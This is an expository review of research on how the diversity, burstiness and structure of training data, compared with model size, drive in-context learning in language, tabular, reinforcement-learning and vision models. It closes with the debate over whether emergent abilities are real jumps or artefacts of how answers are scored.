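Nobody divides ordinary text into labelled tasks, yet models trained on it learn to use the examples in a prompt. Something in the text must therefore have the same effect as the scrambled digits and hidden lists of numbers in the artificial experiments. The most direct evidence points to pairs of similar phrases in the same passage.

### Similar phrases as small tasks

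Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, use the term "parallel structure" for a pair of phrases in a text that resemble two worked examples of one task. For example, a medical text contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". Each phrase is a context followed by a final token, and the task is to supply the year.

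If two phrases belong to the same task, training a model on the first should help it predict the end of the second. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights of a small GPT-2 model by one step on the earlier phrase and measured the strength of the pair as

$$\alpha = \log p_{\text{after}} - \log p_{\text{before}}$$

where p is the probability the model gives to the last token of the later phrase. If that probability rises from 10% to 15%, the strength is 0.41.

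They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, and continued training four GPT-2 models on the damaged text. For comparison, they damaged the same number of tokens chosen at random. In a third version, they damaged tokens that distant context helps to predict but that don't belong to a parallel structure. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy in percentage points above guessing.

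| Parameters | Random tokens damaged | Other long-range links damaged | Parallel structures damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 17.3 | 12.3 | 5.1 |
| 345 million | 34.9 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 42.6 | 37.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 41.2 | 37.6 | 24.0 |

Damaging parallel structures in the training text cut in-context learning accuracy by 51% on average compared with training on undamaged text, while damaging random tokens cut it by 1.5%. Exact repetition explains only part of the 51% drop, since accuracy still fell by 38% when Chen and colleagues left intact the pairs that end in the same two tokens. After fine-tuning, the two groups of models scored within about half a point of each other, so they had not become worse at the tasks themselves.

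These models already had some in-context learning before the experiment, and random tokens may have trained it out of them. So the result is better evidence that parallel structures sustain the ability than that they create it. The loss in accuracy relative to random damage also shrinks with model size, from 71% in the smallest model to 42% in the largest. Larger models may depend less on these pairs, or may have kept more from their original training.

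On this account, the diversity of a text is the number of kinds of parallel structure in it. The pairs that Chen and colleagues found range from repeated phrases and page layouts to basketball players followed by their positions, and the two halves of a pair are 343 tokens apart on average. Nobody has a complete list of these kinds, so we can't count the tasks in web text the way we can count regression problems.

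Some tasks do appear in text almost in the form of a prompt. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examines the translations that happened to be in PaLM's training text by training smaller models on different parts of that text. Passages containing translations made up only 0.5% of a 1-billion-parameter model's data but had an outsized effect on how well it translated.

### Bursts, rare items and shifting labels

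In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked which statistical properties of language favour learning from context. They built a set-up in which a model labels a handwritten character either from memory or from the eight labelled characters before it. Singh, Chan and colleagues later used this set-up to study how the ability to learn from context fades.

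In a "bursty" sequence, the character to be labelled also appears three times among those eight. A second character appears three times too, so choosing the most common label doesn't work. In the other sequences, the characters are random.

The researchers tested learning from context with random labels of 0 and 1, on two characters absent from training. To test storage in the weights, they showed familiar characters with no match in the sequence, where guessing would usually be right about once in 1,600 tries. Their transformer had about 830,000 parameters. Four changes to the data favoured context over storage:

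- **More bursts.** As the share of bursty sequences rose, the model learned more from context and stored less.
- **More and rarer characters.** With 90% of sequences bursty, learning from context improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. It needed both bursts and many characters.
- **Shifting labels.** Each character had several possible labels, but kept one within any sequence, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a text.
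- **More variation within a character.** Using 20 people's drawings of each character worked better than repeating one image, although it made the problem harder.

The last three changes make labels harder to memorise, which fits Nguyen and Reddy's later finding that in-context learning develops when memorising is slow.

In these experiments, no model kept both abilities, whereas language models clearly do. Chan and colleagues then made some characters more common than others, with the frequency of the character at rank r proportional to

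$$\frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

The value of α sets how unevenly the 12,800 characters appear in the training data. At α = 0, all are equally common. At α = 1, the most common character makes up 10% of the data and the top ten make up 29%. At α = 3, the top three make up 97%. The model both learned new characters from context and remembered the ten most common ones only at α = 1. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow the α = 1 curve, though the best α may depend on the training set-up. When the model could answer with any label from training, it often gave one that wasn't in the sequence, so it didn't always use the context unprompted.

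A skewed distribution also has a drawback. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, show mathematically that training distributions with many extreme cases help a model select the right task when the test data differ from the training data, but also make it generalise less well, especially when training data are scarce.

The network's design mattered too. Chan and colleagues ran 60 recurrent networks of similar size with various settings, and none did better than guessing on new characters. Kirsch and colleagues got some in-context learning from recurrent networks, so this failure may be specific to Chan and colleagues' set-up.

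### Repetition teaches copying

In text, bursts take the form of repeated words and phrases, which induction heads exploit. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text with the word-pair statistics of web pages. They varied two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability is how often the same token follows as before. Induction heads formed roughly when

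$$\text{reliability} > 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

For the heads to form, reliability must be about 37% if 10% of tokens are such repeats, and about 89% if only 1% are. Reliability matters more than frequency: heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 50%, but not at a frequency of 50% and a reliability of 10%, although the number of repeated pairs is the same. In separate runs on real web text, Aoyama and colleagues found that model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, did not affect when the heads appeared.

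Copying is only one part of in-context learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) tested whether the other parts depend on it. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same varied text, but for one they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. That model was 66% less accurate than the other at repeating random tokens. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

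They then gave both models 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples each. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. When no example shared its answer with the question, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% while the altered one rose to 22.1%, so part of the ordinary model's score had come from copying answers from the prompt.

These scores are low, and the main results come from one run of each model, but Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters. Their results, together with the parallel-structure results, suggest that text full of exact repetition mainly teaches a model to copy, while looser similarities between phrases teach it to produce new answers.

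### The source of the text can matter more than its volume

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, compared whole sources of text by training 1.3-billion-parameter versions of HyperCLOVA, Naver's Korean counterpart of GPT-3, on different parts of its data. They trained nearly all the models on about 150 billion tokens, repeating the smaller collections as needed.

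The table shows scores on two tests, each run with no examples and with 70. The first test is judging film reviews, scored by accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. The second is sorting news headlines by topic, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Always choosing the most common topic gives an F1 of 8.

| Training text | Distinct tokens (billions) | Reviews, no examples | Reviews, 70 examples | Headlines, no examples | Headlines, 70 examples |
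|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 150 | 61.7 | 84.6 | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| Blogs | 150 | 75.3 | 83.5 | 49.3 | 60.7 |
| Online communities | 82.5 | 69.4 | 57.8 | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| News | 73.1 | 55.0 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 14.4 |
| Questions and answers | 27.0 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 36.1 | 9.2 |
| Five mixed public datasets | 5.9 | 72.5 | 69.9 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| Communities and news | 150 | 66.9 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 8.2 |
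| Communities and questions | 109.5 | 59.3 | 76.4 | 45.4 | 57.0 |

All these models are the same size, but examples help some of them and harm others. The models trained only on online communities or only on questions and answers did worse on both tests when given examples. A model trained on both sources gained 17 points on reviews and 12 on headlines. Combining communities with news had no such benefit, so mixing sources is not enough.

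The amount of text mattered less. When Shin and colleagues cut the full mixture to a random 6 billion tokens, the model still scored 74.7 on reviews and 30.2 on headlines with examples, well above the model trained on 150 billion tokens of communities and news. Training on the five mixed datasets also gave better results than training on the news collection, which is 12 times larger. Too little text still hurt, since the 6-billion-token model scored far below the one trained on the full mixture.

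Training on text related to the test task didn't guarantee in-context learning either. The model trained on news classified headlines well with no examples in the prompt but badly with 70. After fine-tuning, it did as well on headlines as the model trained on all the data, so it had the knowledge it needed but couldn't use the examples in the prompt.

The blog model is hard to reconcile with a simple diversity requirement, because training on a single source was enough for in-context learning. However, blogs cover many subjects and styles, so the number of sources is a poor measure of variety. The main scores also vary by several points with the choice of examples.

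### How new is a "new" task?

A model may seem to learn a new task when it is only choosing among families of tasks it was trained on. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) trained a 9.5-million-parameter transformer on mixtures of mathematical functions. Each prompt gave examples of one function, and the model had to predict that function's next value.

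After training on straight lines and sine waves, the model could fit an unfamiliar line or an unfamiliar wave. But its predictions were erratic when the function was a weighted sum of a line and a wave and both contributed substantially. The model could also fit waves with fairly rare frequencies, but it failed as frequencies became so extreme that they were almost absent from the training data. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

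Larger models were generally better at choosing the right family. On one mixture, a model with 200,000 parameters did much worse than the standard one, though size made no difference on another kind of function.

"New" can therefore mean a new member of a familiar family or a new family. The unseen regression tasks in Raventós and colleagues' experiment were all new members of a familiar family, so success on them is little evidence that a model can learn a new family. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* points out that no method can learn tasks totally unrelated to those it trained on, so some overlap with training is always necessary.

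Yadlowsky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clearly defined what counts as a task family in natural language. GPT-3's symbol puzzle, for example, could count as a new task or as a combination of two old ones. Whether a language model has learned something absent from its training is a matter of degree and depends on how finely one divides tasks.

### Training on the particular skill

Experiments suggest that models learn different ways of using a prompt from different kinds of text. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models invented word endings, such as -or for "big", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". The prompt gives "zud-or-um" for one big "zud", and the model has to produce the form for many big "wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example answers "wug-or-um".

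Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer and eight the right one. Size did not explain the difference, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied the answer while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model applied the definitions.

Yang and colleagues then continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training on a billion tokens that included natural passages in which a term is defined and later used made no difference. Training on synthetic documents that defined endings and then required their use did teach the skill. Training on definition exercises made from real documents improved accuracy when a prompt gave labels new meanings, but didn't help with the endings. The gains should have carried over if in-context learning were a single general ability.

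The arrangement of the data may also matter. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the same 20,000 additions, one trained on them as separate problems and the other as one long sequence. Training on separate problems improved in-context learning more. The researchers attribute this to more varied contexts, though the long sequence may also have changed the number of useful weight updates.

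*LECAT* (2026) tests how flexibly models connect categories with their features. Scores stayed flat across model sizes, and varied wording in the training text helped more than verbatim repetition. The best data mixture also depended on model size, so a result about diversity at one size may not hold at another.

### Nobody seems to have varied diversity and size separately at scale

To separate the effects of model size and data diversity, researchers would have to train language models of several sizes from scratch on text of varying diversity, keep the amount of training comparable, and then measure few-shot learning. No such experiment with large models appears to have been published.

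Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Scale*, come closest. They estimate a collection's diversity by taking batches of its text, finding which of GPT-2's parameters matter most for predicting each batch, and averaging the distances between the results. Patents score 0.158, medical abstracts 0.168, and an equal mix 0.195. They trained models of 51 million to 7 billion parameters on each collection, and those trained on more diverse collections had lower loss on general web text.

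But loss is a poor substitute for few-shot accuracy when the training text varies. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, the online-communities model had the second-lowest loss of the seven single-source models but hardly learned from examples. Miranda and colleagues also gave their largest models very little training. They trained the 117-million-parameter model on 2.2 billion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter one on about 6 million, less than one token per thousand parameters. One can therefore compare the three collections at a given model size, but not the effect of diversity at different sizes.

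Shin and colleagues trained some models with 6.9 billion parameters, but at that size they varied only the amount of text. Chen and colleagues measured few-shot accuracy at four sizes, but they took existing models and trained them further on damaged text, and the largest had 1.6 billion parameters.

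## Does the pattern hold outside language?

Outside language, researchers can often control the training tasks much more closely than they can with web text. In-context learning doesn't require billions of parameters there, since smaller models can learn in context to fill in tables, play generated games or process images. The evidence that it needs varied training tasks is stronger than the evidence that it needs a very large model, although larger models often make better use of that variety.

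### Small networks that learn from a table

Suppose a table lists patients, one per row, with their age, blood pressure and whether they have a certain disease, and the task is to predict whether new patients have it. For about 20 years, the strongest method was gradient-boosted decision trees, which must be trained separately on each table. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer called TabPFN that takes the whole table as its prompt. The labelled rows serve as examples, and the network predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

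TabPFN learned to do this from artificial tables. For each one, a program follows three steps:

1. It randomly chooses the size of the table and draws a network of causes and effects.
2. It feeds random numbers into the network's starting points and passes them along the links. Each link transforms them, for example with a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise.
3. It picks some points in the network as columns and another as the label, then makes the table more realistic by distorting or deleting some values.

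The transformer receives the labels of some rows and predicts the labels of the others. Training took about 2 million steps with 64 new tables in each, or roughly 130 million tables. It ran for two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst 0. On the 29 datasets where the label is a category, TabPFN averaged 0.939 without tuning. CatBoost, the strongest tree method, averaged 0.752 without tuning and 0.822 with up to four hours of tuning. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per dataset, including four passes over differently prepared copies of the table, which it averages. Scaled scores can make small differences in accuracy look large, but TabPFN also matched the next best method with only half as many labelled rows.

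*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developer Prior Labs, lists each version's parameter count and the largest tables that version supports. The parameter counts are for predicting categories.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| v2 (the 2025 study) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
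| 3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many parameters as TabPFN v2. TabPFN v2 handles tables with ten times as many rows as the first version, with about a quarter of the parameters. Its design and training tables changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the improvement didn't need a larger network. More recent versions have grown again, and the TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets.

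TabPFN was trained only on artificial tables, so it can't have seen the real tables it was tested on. The two may still be similar, because the researchers designed the generator to imitate real tables and chose its settings using a separate set of real datasets. TabPFN may therefore be learning new tasks of a familiar kind. According to *TabPFN-3.5*, earlier models of this kind fell behind tuned conventional methods when the rows to be predicted came from a later period, or from a group, such as a hospital, that was missing from the labelled rows. Version 3.5 narrowed this gap, but Prior Labs had both adjusted the artificial tables and doubled the network's width, so either change could explain the improvement. In *Real-TabPFN* (2025), further training of v2 on real tables improved its results on 29 small datasets, which suggests that the artificial tables lacked something.

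### More tables or a larger network?

*Mitra* (2025) compares networks of 4 to 24 layers trained on the same mixture of artificial tables. Deeper networks did better, but the gains began to level off beyond 12 layers. Gains during training also levelled off after about 37 million tables. Every training step used new tables, so this experiment can't separate the effect of more tables from the effect of more training.

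*PluRel* (2026) does separate them, for databases made up of several linked tables. The researchers varied the number of artificial databases, N, independently of the number of training tokens. When there were enough tokens, the loss on unseen databases followed

$$L(N) = A N^{-\alpha} + C$$

where A, α and C are fitted constants. With a fixed number of databases, more training eventually made the model worse on new ones, as Raventós and colleagues found for regression with too few tasks. But with a fixed amount of training, adding databases also made the model worse beyond some point, because it saw too little of each. Diversity therefore helps only if training grows with it.

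In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) varied model size, among other factors, across more than 6,000 training runs of TabPFN-like networks. When they tested on artificial tables, it was better to put more of any extra compute into a larger network, but on real tables it was better to put more of it into additional training data. A developer who tested only on artificial tables would therefore overestimate the value of model size.

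Hog and colleagues also found that the maximum size of the training tables should increase with compute. Training only on small tables gave worse results, and so did using the full range of table sizes at every compute budget. The best range of tasks thus depends on how much training the network will get.

### Learning new games by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and training makes rewarded actions more likely. An agent can also learn in context, improving over several attempts at a new game while its weights stay fixed. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained DeepMind's Adaptive Agent to do this in a simulated three-dimensional world.

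Each task combines a layout, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. In one test, the agent must hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The agent gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between them.

The score with a single trial measures zero-shot performance, and the improvement with more trials measures in-context learning. The main agent had 353 million parameters and a pool of 25 billion training tasks. It improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 unseen test tasks, and on 30 hand-designed tasks it improved about as quickly as human players. It could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in the training world.

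**Model size.** Bauer and colleagues trained seven agents of 41 to 533 million parameters for the same number of steps. Larger agents scored higher, and their advantage grew with the number of trials, so size helped in-context learning more than zero-shot performance. But each training step takes more compute for a larger agent. When the researchers compared the agents at equal total compute, the best had 141 million parameters and the larger ones did worse, possibly in part because they ran inefficiently while playing. When the researchers counted only the compute used to adjust the weights, larger agents did better, though by less than at equal steps.

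The largest network also spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly by imitating a trained agent with 76 million parameters. Without this imitation, it did worse than an agent of that smaller size trained from scratch.

Extending an agent's memory from 600 to 4,200 steps improved its scores, particularly when it had many trials, and the benefit remained at equal compute. Longer memory helped even when a shorter memory could have held all the trials. This agrees with Kirsch and colleagues' finding that memory predicted learning better than parameter count. In the size experiments, Bauer and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed so that larger agents would not also have longer memories.

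**Number of tasks.** They also compared the pool of 25 billion tasks with one of 200 million. Agents of 76 and 175 million parameters both did better with the larger pool, and the larger agent benefited more. Yet neither agent can have come close to using up even the smaller pool. Training lasted 25 billion steps, a trial takes at least 75, and the agent played each selected task for 30 episodes of one or more trials. The number of tasks it trained on was therefore at most

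$$\frac{25 \times 10^{9}}{75 \times 30} \approx 11 \text{ million}.$$

The difference more likely comes from variety. The smaller pool combines 4,000 layouts with 50,000 games, while the larger one combines 50,000 layouts with 500,000 games.

Another experiment supports this. Bauer and colleagues trained agents of five sizes on the pool of 200 million tasks, and others on a similar number of tasks all set in one empty room. Scores kept improving up to the largest agent, which had 175 million parameters, when layouts varied, but fell above 112 million parameters in the empty room. A larger agent seems to need more varied tasks to benefit from its size. However, the two groups had imitated different teachers, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment also can't show how few tasks would be enough, since even the empty room had 50,000 games.

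Later work used far fewer tasks. *Vintix* (2025) describes an agent trained on 87 tasks, many of them in simulated robot control. It improved by trial and error on some new tasks but could not handle very different ones. It reached 47% of an expert's score at unlocking a door and 31% at opening one inwards. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on hundreds of tasks and report clear gains on tasks held out of training. They also changed the training method, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra tasks.

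### Does CLIP recognise things it has never seen?

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from captioned images. One network processes the image and another processes the caption, and training makes their outputs similar when the image and caption belong together. To classify a photograph, a tester writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "A photo of a tench", and chooses the caption whose output is closest to the image's. The test is zero-shot, but CLIP's training data may have contained thousands of captioned photographs of tench.

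In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, then searched five training collections for images that showed each concept and had captions naming it. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of CLIP models with the same 150-million-parameter design. The columns show how many matching images the researchers found for a concept. The number in each collection's name is its approximate size in millions of images.

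| Training data | None | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4 | 12 | 17 | 27 | 39 |
| CC-12M | 16 | 26 | 32 | 46 | 57 |
| YFCC-15M | 21 | 25 | 30 | 39 | 46 |
| LAION-400M | 52 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 71 |

For the model trained on CC-12M, every tenfold increase in matching images adds about 10 points of accuracy, so steady gains require exponentially more images. Udandarao and colleagues found the same pattern in all the models they tested, including image generators. It persisted when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and in a model trained only on artificial images and captions.

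"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" concludes that CLIP's results aren't zero-shot generalisation, because the models do well mainly on concepts that are common in their training data. The same objection applies to GPT-3's translations, which may also depend on examples in its training data.

One result in the table also seems to count against that conclusion. The LAION-400M model scores 52% on concepts with no matching images, far better than the CC-3M model on concepts with up to 100 matching images. Some of this could be real generalisation, but many of the "missing" concepts were probably present, because the search was imperfect and the score is the same for concepts with one to ten matches. The study also didn't vary the frequency of a single concept while keeping everything else fixed, so common things may be easier to recognise for reasons other than their frequency.

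Udandarao and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison of model size and training data. They tested 40 CLIP models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, and on a new test of 290 rare concepts such as "wormsnake". Here are the accuracies, in percent, for two sizes of model trained on three collections of web images.

| Training data | ImageNet, 150 million parameters | ImageNet, 428 million | Rare concepts, 150 million | Rare concepts, 428 million |
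|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 67.0 | 72.7 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| LAION-2B | 70.2 | 75.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |
| DataComp | 73.5 | 79.2 | 52.9 | 63.0 |

Nearly tripling the parameters adds 5 or 6 points on ImageNet and 7 to 10 on rare concepts. Changing the training data can help as much, since the smaller model trained on DataComp beats the larger one trained on LAION-400M on both tests. Accuracy is much lower with less data. The 150-million-parameter model scores 37% on ImageNet after training on CC-12M and 17% after training on CC-3M. Even 17% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so a model can succeed on a zero-shot test without being very large or training on hundreds of millions of images. But these collections differ in size, quality and diversity, so the comparison can't show which of those matters most.

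Gathering more web images may not help much with rare concepts. Over two thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training collections, and mostly the same concepts were rare in each collection.

### A visual model with one million parameters

Some image models learn from examples in a prompt, as language models do. The prompt might show a rainy photograph beside the same scene without rain, then a new rainy photograph for the model to edit in the same way. In *Beyond Model Size*, Khatri, Landgraf and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 million parameters on about 70,000 images and seven tasks, including removing rain, finding edges and estimating depth. They compared it with several larger models, the largest of which, LVM, has 7 billion parameters.

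The tiny model did well on familiar tasks with new images. On a new collection of rainy photographs, it scored 0.85 on a measure of similarity to the correct image, while the best of the larger models scored 0.54. But the comparison favoured the tiny model, because the larger ones convert images into a limited set of codes, which loses fine detail, and two of them had not been explicitly trained to remove rain.

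The model failed when the examples represented a task differently from its training. It had learned to show depth in shades of grey, and when the examples used blue to red instead, its error rose from 0.26 to 0.55. Returning the original photograph unchanged would have given an error of 0.52. LVM had the same problem, with an error of 0.33 for grey maps and 0.54 for coloured ones. A model 7,000 times larger was hardly better at following the new examples.

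The tiny model had not been trained to colour black-and-white photographs. It got the best scores of any model, but only because it returned the photograph almost unchanged, which keeps the error in each pixel small. LVM, which had been trained on this task, added plausible colours but scored worse. Khatri and colleagues argue that pixel error can't be used to tell whether a model has followed its examples.

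They conclude that these models mostly do task recognition, meaning that they use the prompt to choose among tasks they already know. This is unsurprising for the tiny model, which trained on only seven tasks. In the artificial experiments, small transformers had to train on hundreds or thousands of tasks before they could learn new ones. One of the larger models, MAE-VQGAN, roughly followed the coloured depth examples, with an error of 0.50. It may have helped that MAE-VQGAN had trained on figures from computer vision papers, which show many kinds of image side by side. But its error was only slightly lower than the error from returning the original photograph.

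## Is the onset a jump or a slope?

In-context learning can appear suddenly in each training run and still improve gradually with model size. Whether it looks sudden depends partly on which of three curves a researcher draws:

- **One run per size.** Researchers train one model of each size and plot its final score against its number of parameters. The GPT-3 results and most of the 2022 survey of emergent abilities are of this kind.
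- **One run over time.** They save copies of a single model during training and test each copy.
- **Many runs per size.** They train many models of each size that differ only in their random seeds, then plot the average score or the share of runs that succeed.

The common belief in a sudden onset comes mainly from curves that plot one training run per model size. These curves are the hardest to interpret, because the scoring method, wide gaps between sizes, or luck in a particular run can produce a steep rise.

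### How a scoring rule can make a slope look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose the right answer is five tokens long and a model gets credit only if every token is correct. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

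$$\text{accuracy} = p^5$$

At p = 0.5 the model scores 3%, at 0.8 it scores 33%, and at 0.95 it scores 77%. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives partial credit, and that count falls in proportion to the error rate, from 2.5 per answer to 1 and then to 0.25.

To connect p with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token follows a power law. On answers of L tokens, a model with N parameters then has

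$$\text{accuracy} \approx \left(e^{-(c/N)^{a}}\right)^{L}$$

where c and a are positive constants. The table shows an example in which the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Accuracy, one token | Accuracy, five tokens | Wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
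| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

Nothing special happens at any size in this example. But a researcher who tested only the first two models and the last would see the ability go from missing to present.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply. According to the post, the steep curve still matters because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a series of steps without a mistake.

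Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. A model gets full credit for a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and otherwise gets nothing. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out two statistical problems. If a model's true accuracy is 0.1%, it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so a small test set can make a weak ability look absent. And if a series contains few large models, nobody can see how performance changes between their sizes.

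### Three tests of the explanation

In their first test, Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two worked examples and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. The improvement looked smooth when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. They also generated more test questions, and every model scored above chance on the larger set.

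But the evidence for smoothness is thin, because only four model sizes were available: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model was missing, so the test does not cover the range just above 6.7 billion, where accuracy on two-digit addition had risen from 12% to 56%.

Applying the formula in reverse to those two scores gives the accuracy per digit. It would have risen from 34% to 74% if every answer had two digits, or from 49% to 82% if every answer had three. Either way, the error rate per digit fell by more than 60% when the model doubled in size, after hardly changing between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The calculation is rough, since failing to carry a 1 can make two digits wrong. But it suggests that the rise in GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy was real, though all-or-nothing scoring exaggerated it.

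The second test used published results from BIG-Bench. Over 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had marked as emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. That figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations, some of which will look like jumps by chance.

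They then took several tasks on which the performance of LaMDA models seemed to jump under multiple-choice grading. When they rescored these tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images. One kind of network compressed photographs and rebuilt them, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result from small transformers that labelled handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model labelled several images in a row correctly. This set-up was based on Chan and colleagues' experiments.

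This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their work should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Does partial credit remove every jump?

The 2022 survey had already considered whether scoring without partial credit explains the onset. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answer improved with model size even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer, also show an onset.

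Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, but it applies to each question separately. On a test with thousands of questions, the correct option should overtake the others at different model sizes for different questions, so the overall score should rise smoothly. If the score stays flat and then climbs, the correct option must have begun to overtake the others on many questions at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why.

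Jason Wei, the survey's first author, replied further in a post called *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that exact match is often the right measure, because only 38 is a useful answer when someone asks a chatbot for 15 + 23. Some jumps also remain when the metric gives partial credit. On a task that converts phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Wei replies to the objection about gaps between model sizes that the curve might well look smooth if one could test every size in between. But it would still be flat up to some point and then rise, and one could not predict the rise from the flat part.

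Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, make several criticisms of the evidence from the GPT-3 and BIG-Bench tests:

- **Edit distance ignores the size of an error.** The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but needs only one correction.
- **A logarithmic vertical axis hides jumps.** When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy with more test questions, they used an axis on which a rise from 10% to almost 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 1% to 10%.
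- **The match with theory is only visual.** They report no error bounds or statistical test for the claim that real scores follow their formula.
- **The bar for emergence was too high.** Their measure divides the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring sizes, and Berti and colleagues report that they required a result above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

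The point about edit distance is the weakest of these, because a model that gets three of four digits right has done most of the calculation correctly, whichever digit is wrong. The point about the axis is stronger, because it concerns the same large rise that the partial-credit measure was meant to explain away.

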